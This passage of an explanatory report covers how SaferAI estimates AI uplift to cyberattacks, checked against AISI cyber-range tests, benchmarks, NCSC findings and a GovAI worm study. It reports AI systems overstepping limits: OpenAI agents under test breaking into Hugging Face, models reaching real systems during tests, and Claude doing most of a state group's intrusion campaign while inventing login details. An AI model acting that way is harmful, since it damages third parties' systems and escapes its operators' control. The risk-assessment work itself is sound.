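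$$\text{share of step } i = \frac{\ln(p_i^{\text{AI}} / p_i^{\text{baseline}})}{\sum_j \ln(p_j^{\text{AI}} / p_j^{\text{baseline}})}$$

Execution leads in the late-2025 setting because it has both the lowest baseline and the largest increase. Initial Access leads in the saturated setting, and would do so even if Execution's most likely value had stayed at its late-2025 level. That value is slightly lower in the saturated setting, another case in which the more capable AI appears to help less.

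The smaller shares are less reliable. SaferAI fits a smooth curve to each set of estimates, which alone can shift the most likely value. For example, Exfiltration rises from 85% to 91% in SaferAI's output, even though the estimators did not reconsider it. Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement rise by only about as much in the late-2025 setting, so some of their apparent uplift could come from the curve fitting.

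AI also changes the other risk factors. In the late-2025 setting, the LLM estimators' most likely number of groups rises from 10 to 12, and attempts per group rise from 200 to 215 a year. Damage per successful attack rises from about $0.8 million to $0.9 million. The same simplified method gives a yearly loss of about $250 million, 2.4 times the baseline. More than half of this increase comes from the higher success rate and about a fifth from the additional groups. In the saturated setting, the loss is more than five times the baseline.

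SaferAI calculates its own totals with a Monte Carlo simulation. In each of 100,000 rounds, the simulation draws a random value for each factor from the estimators' ranges and multiplies the values together. The spread of the results shows which totals are likely, given how uncertain the estimators were.

In the late-2025 setting, the gang's simulated chance of success is between 0.4% and 15%, and the yearly loss is between $9 million and $1.7 billion (these ranges cover 90% of the results). The most likely loss is $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million baseline. Comparing these two figures doesn't show how much difference AI makes, because the baseline comes from multiplying most likely values, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a long tail of very costly outcomes. SaferAI instead measures uplift by comparing the simulation's average with AI to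 its average without AI.

### Results across the nine scenarios

By this measure, risk rises in seven of the nine scenarios in the late-2025 setting. Amateur phishing and invoice fraud show the largest increase, which the LLM estimators attributed to AI's ability to research people and write personalised emails. More skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than beginners.

Risk is higher in the saturated setting, sometimes because AI gets past a specific obstacle. For sabotage of a large electricity utility, the LLM estimators consistently rated the AI of late 2025 as unable to help much with sophisticated exploits, but rated an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks as probably able to.

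Five tactics contribute most to the higher chance of success: Initial Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement and Impact. Their order varies between scenarios, and in some, Initial Access becomes less likely to succeed. The result also depends partly on which questions SaferAI asked. In the ransomware scenario for smaller firms, the estimators reconsidered only these five tactics. The list therefore reflects where the model has room for improvement as well as where AI is useful.

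None of the four risk factors is the largest contributor to the increase in every case. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest, which is surprising because people often expect AI to make attacks faster. The LLM estimators' reasoning was that more attempts would draw more police attention and that attackers would run short of infrastructure.

SaferAI also distinguishes three kinds of uplift:

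- **Efficacy uplift** is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. It is above one in seven of the nine scenarios in the late-2025 setting. The exceptions are data theft using purchased login details and state espionage.
- **Volume uplift** is the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it, counting both new attackers and extra attempts. It is largest for amateur phishing and for data theft with purchased login details, where the additional attacks outweigh the lack of any improvement in the success rate.
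- **Target uplift** means that AI lets attackers go after larger or better-defended victims. SaferAI has no formula for it and compares the paired scenarios instead. It found no clear sign of target uplift in ransomware, where AI increased attacks on small firms much more than on large ones. The evidence on infrastructure was mixed, with more groups attacking large utilities but a smaller rise in successful attacks there than at small ones.

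### Why AI sometimes appears to reduce risk

In the late-2025 setting, estimated risk falls for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. SaferAI gives two explanations, which it thinks work together.

One possible explanation for the fall in risk is that AI gets in the way. According to the LLM estimators, the tools of late 2025 could mislead expert attackers or slow them down. The four risk factors are multiplied together, so a 10% fall in each lowers the total by 34%. But a skilled attacker can stop using a tool that doesn't help, and even by the estimators' own account, state operators could probably limit the problem. This explanation therefore doesn't convincingly account for a lasting fall in risk.

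The other is a side effect of the method. Many baseline ranges are lopsided, with a long tail of high values that raises the average. The LLM estimators often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. For quantities, SaferAI calculates the average as

$$\text{average} = \frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

Suppose a factor has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40, which gives an average of 13.5. If an estimator keeps the 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average drops by about a quarter, to 10, even though the estimator never suggested that AI would reduce the factor.

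SaferAI does not calculate how much each cause contributes to the fall. For large-firm ransomware, the narrower ranges are probably an important cause. The chance of success rises in that scenario and the number of attacks does not appear to fall, so the decrease must come from the damage estimate, where the LLM estimators' reasoning about the ransom is most questionable. For espionage, all four factors fall, which could reflect either cause. The narrower ranges also lower individual factors in several other scenarios, but increases in other factors hide the effect, so the uplift estimates for those scenarios may also be too low.

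SaferAI presents its results as illustrations rather than forecasts, and warns against using the exact numbers for decisions without further validation. It considers the results more useful for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. Even these comparisons need care when the estimated change is small, because the choice of range can turn an increase into a decrease.

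## Checking the estimates against tests and real attacks

SaferAI has not yet checked its models against data on real incidents, so nobody knows how accurate they are. Evidence from 2026 allows a partial check. The late-2025 setting dates from October 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Researchers have tested newer AI models on whole intrusions, and attackers have begun using AI to carry out several stages of an attack.

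### Benchmarks at their limit

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April, solved every Cybench task they attempted, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's technical report on Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 tasks and no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the most capable models.

BountyBench is harder to judge because Stanford AIMS Lab's compilation of scores, *BountyBench*, has results for only 28% of the possible pairings of its ten AI agents and 24 items. The saturated setting requires AI to solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks, and the available scores support this only for Cybench.

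That half makes little difference to the ransomware example. Setting the two attack steps that depend on Cybench (Lateral Movement and Impact) to their saturated values raises the attack's chance of success from 10.4% to 10.8%. The rest of the rise to 13.2% depends on BountyBench.

When every leading model passes a benchmark, the result still shows the minimum those models can do. If the tasks resemble the obstacles in a real attack, estimators can focus on whatever else might stop the attacker. But the score no longer distinguishes between the models. SaferAI's curves end at the hardest task, so two models with perfect scores receive the same estimate even if only one of them can run an entire intrusion alone.

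The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the same problem with its short hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt, though each would take a human expert at least eight hours. Testers are therefore turning to more realistic exercises. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes an exercise from the testing company Irregular that measures skills such as gaining wider permissions and reaching a restricted network.

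### Whole intrusions on simulated networks

AISI also runs *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an AI has to chain many steps without human help. It has published results for three of them.

| Range | Task | Runs in which the AI finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Steal data from a small, weakly defended company | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Attack an industrial control system | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
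| Zero Energy | Take control of the research systems of a well-defended company | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

The Last Ones has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes them as running from reconnaissance, through password theft and movement between machines, to the removal of data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. With the same computing budget per run, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. No model completed all 32 steps until April 2026.

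The stage that stops weaker models is harder to identify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. SaferAI's framework can account for missing skill by lowering the probability for that tactic. Failure to keep a long plan going doesn't belong to any particular tactic, so splitting the attack into stages may hide it.

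Zero Energy is much harder. Its designers did not plant a route for the AI to find, and they divided the network into corporate, management and research areas with strong login controls and automated protection on each machine. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If the model's true success rate on this network were below 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

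These success rates can't replace SaferAI's 13.2%, which is an average over many firms, some of which notice the intruder and respond. Zero Energy is a single network, which the models attacked repeatedly. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of the main Windows protections, and no person or AI was responding to alarms. The models also didn't have to steal or encrypt anything.

Given this result, the LLM estimators' argument that AI cannot overcome a well-divided network, however capable it is, now looks too strong. But the evidence is weaker than it could have been, because an error in AISI's router settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The range therefore tested Initial Access, and perhaps some of Lateral Movement, less thoroughly than AISI had planned.

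SaferAI's nine human experts seem to have been more accurate on this point. They attributed most of the improvement in the late-2025 setting to Privilege Escalation and little to Lateral Movement, but gave Lateral Movement a larger share in the saturated setting. Results from cyber ranges fit that order, since AI began to finish long intrusions only after late 2025.

### People with and without AI

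A range measures what an AI can do alone. The most direct way to measure uplift is to compare how people do on the same kind of task with and without AI, but there is much less evidence from such comparisons. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

In an early study reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), 62 Meta employees attempted two similar hacking challenges, the first with only the internet to help them and the second with Meta's Llama 3 405B model as well. Half of them were experienced in offensive security. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model. The finding is stronger because everyone did the unassisted challenge first, so practice should have made the model look more useful. But the model was far weaker than those of 2026, and it answered questions, whereas a modern agent can carry out the work itself.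 A beginner who hands an intrusion to such an agent may do about as well as the agent, so the study is weak evidence about uplift now.

Such studies may become more important as criminals build AI into their routines. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, warns that this will make data on attacks without AI harder to get. Analysts may then have no reliable baseline except the one they create by recruiting participants. Several of the paper's writers work at SaferAI, so its criticisms of SaferAI's approach come partly from the people who developed it.

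### Attacks in which AI carried out several stages

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points in each campaign. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

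This case is a useful check on SaferAI's espionage scenario. The estimated risk in that scenario fell in the late-2025 setting, partly because the LLM estimators expected AI to mislead expert attackers. Claude did mislead the group at times, but the group still gave it most of the work, which suggests that the AI helped overall. Nobody can calculate the uplift without knowing how many organisations the group would have broken into unaided.

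Some later incidents had no human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, counts this as a complete real-world kill chain, including the discovery of new flaws. According to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), models from several companies reached real systems during tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. SaferAI's formula doesn't cover such cases because it starts with the number of human individuals or groups who choose to attack.

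The broadest evidence about criminals comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which in late November reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises its findings. Attackers are using agent software designed for security testing, often with cheap AI models. The agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people, but they exploit familiar weaknesses and are easy to detect.

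This points towards an increase in the number of attacks, which SaferAI calls volume uplift. In the ransomware example, the LLM estimators predicted very little of it from existing groups, with attempts rising from 200 to 215 a year. The NCSC's account suggests that this estimate was too low, but it doesn't include the number of attempts per group, so we can't use it to calculate a better one.

### More flaws found, no matching rise in exploitation yet

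Software flaws can show whether help at one stage of an attack carries over to the next. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in October 2026, and that large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. But by early November, experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

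An AI that finds twice as many flaws doesn't double the chance that an intrusion succeeds. The attacker still has to turn a flaw into a working attack, find a victim who hasn't fixed it and get through the rest of the network. Many of these discoveries also help defenders, who can fix a flaw before anyone uses it.

But if attackers exploit even a small, steady share of recorded flaws, they will exploit more of them as the total grows. At 1%, for example, they would exploit 500 out of 50,000 flaws and 1,000 out of 100,000. The number of attacks would not necessarily double, since attackers can use one flaw for a single intrusion or for thousands. Exploitation may also increase later, because attackers need time to use new flaws, and the NCSC reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks three weeks after Horne spoke.

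### Estimating one severe scenario

In its 2026 study of computer worms, malicious programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, GovAI focused on one AI ability and one severe outcome. SaferAI's work was broader, estimating the effect of many levels of AI ability on nine kinds of attack.

The ability is developing what GovAI calls *elite exploits*, which work against widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and spread without anyone clicking on anything. GovAI considers them the main bottleneck for worms that destroy or encrypt data. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two major worms of 2017, both relied on exploits that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. GovAI estimates that they caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively, and that worse versions could have caused about $100 billion.

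Between July 2025 and January 2026, GovAI surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents. They estimated the damage in 2026 if AI improved no further, then again assuming that AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months. In the second case, their median estimate of expected annual damage was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars. Their estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled.

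These multiples aren't comparable with SaferAI's because GovAI's baseline includes the AI of 2025, while SaferAI's excludes useful AI. GovAI also asked what would follow if AI gained a certain ability. Its respondents therefore didn't have to interpret a benchmark score, but their answers don't show whether any model has that ability. The median expert expected AI to gain it in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Both estimates predate Mythos Preview, and GovAI now considers them conservative.

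The respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk, but they disagreed sharply about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers already are. They also disagreed about how much safeguards would help. Their agreement on the total is weaker evidence because they reached it from different assumptions and the sample is small. GovAI treats its figures as accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

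### Objections to the whole framework

**Attackers and defenders adapt.** SaferAI estimates the success of a fixed attack against fixed defences, but a firm that suffers many attacks will improve its security, and attackers will change their methods in response. Jackson and colleagues note that a model could include these reactions, but it would need many more uncertain estimates. Modellers could instead keep the model simple and update it often, although workshop participants doubted that the field has enough people and money to do so. The assumption of fixed defences may be roughly right in the short run. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers, because automated defences are not reliable enough.

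**Rare disasters can dominate the average.** Suppose a worm has a 2% chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage. That adds $400 million to the expected yearly loss, more than the roughly $250 million estimated for the ransomware scenario in the late-2025 setting. Yet on average, the worm would be absent from the records in 49 years out of 50. A method that favours common attacks can easily leave such an event out. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may give only a lower bound on total risk. Modelling each possible disaster separately, as GovAI does, is only a partial remedy because it covers only the disasters someone has thought of.

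**New kinds of attack have no baseline.** If nobody could carry out an attack before AI, its baseline is zero, so uplift can't be calculated as a ratio. An analyst can still estimate the added damage in dollars. SaferAI defends its approach by arguing that new attacks will be a small part of the risk over its one-year horizon. The NCSC's reports of familiar weaknesses support this for ordinary crime, but the Hugging Face break-in shows that exceptions can arise quickly.

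**Not every attacker has unrestricted access.** SaferAI assumes every attacker can use the AI without safeguards, and AISI makes a similar assumption in its range tests. Companies can restrict their strongest models, but they can't control open models, whose weights (the numbers that define a trained AI) are free to download. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the leading restricted models at hacking. The NCSC also found attackers buying access from illegal resellers. SaferAI's assumption therefore overstates what most criminals can use when a powerful model first appears, but it may become realistic within months. AISI cautions that open models might not match the most recent jumps in ability as quickly.

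**One agent may run every stage.** Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI that is good at one stage is probably good at others. SaferAI partly accounts for this by estimating the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. But its simulation treats the uncertainty about each factor as independent, so an underestimate at one step doesn't make an underestimate at the next more likely.

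For example, suppose an attack has five steps, and the experts think that with AI each step succeeds either 60% or 80% of the time, with both rates equally likely. If the five rates are independent, the whole attack succeeds 17% of the time on average. If the rates are all high or all low together, the average is 20%, and the chance that all five are high rises from 1 in 32 to 1 in 2. Assuming independence therefore makes very bad outcomes look too unlikely.

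Separate attempts can also affect one another. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model saved time and money by using access that a different model had already gained. A weakness shared across stages can also hurt the attacker, since an agent that is noisy at every stage gives defenders many chances to catch it.

SaferAI agrees that treating the uncertainties as independent is a limitation. Statistical tools can link them, but someone would have to estimate the strength of the link between each pair of attack steps, and nine steps make 36 pairs. SaferAI worries that poor estimates could do more harm than leaving the links out.

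### Asking for the total directly

The LessWrong commenter who questioned SaferAI's multiplication argued that experts could account for many of these effects if they estimated the total directly. The experts would need a full description of the AI, since they could learn little about an AI like Mythos Preview from a benchmark score. The commenter added that if experts agree about each small step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the model that connects the steps to the total, and SaferAI's method hides that disagreement.

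SaferAI replied that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier. When the question is broad, two people may imagine different attacks without realizing it, and so give different totals. SaferAI also cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates, but conceded that they may not apply to cyberattacks. It doesn't know whether better answers about the parts make up for the errors from combining them. It would like to try both methods and use the direct estimates to correct the detailed ones, but hasn't had the time or money. Its one study with human experts took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

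GovAI used both a model and direct estimates for worms. The model multiplied capability, willingness and damage, and produced an estimate of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in added damage from the first major attack. Respondents' direct estimates suggested a three- to fivefold increase in risk. GovAI found the results broadly consistent, but the respondents read an earlier version of its analysis before answering, so their estimates were not an independent check.
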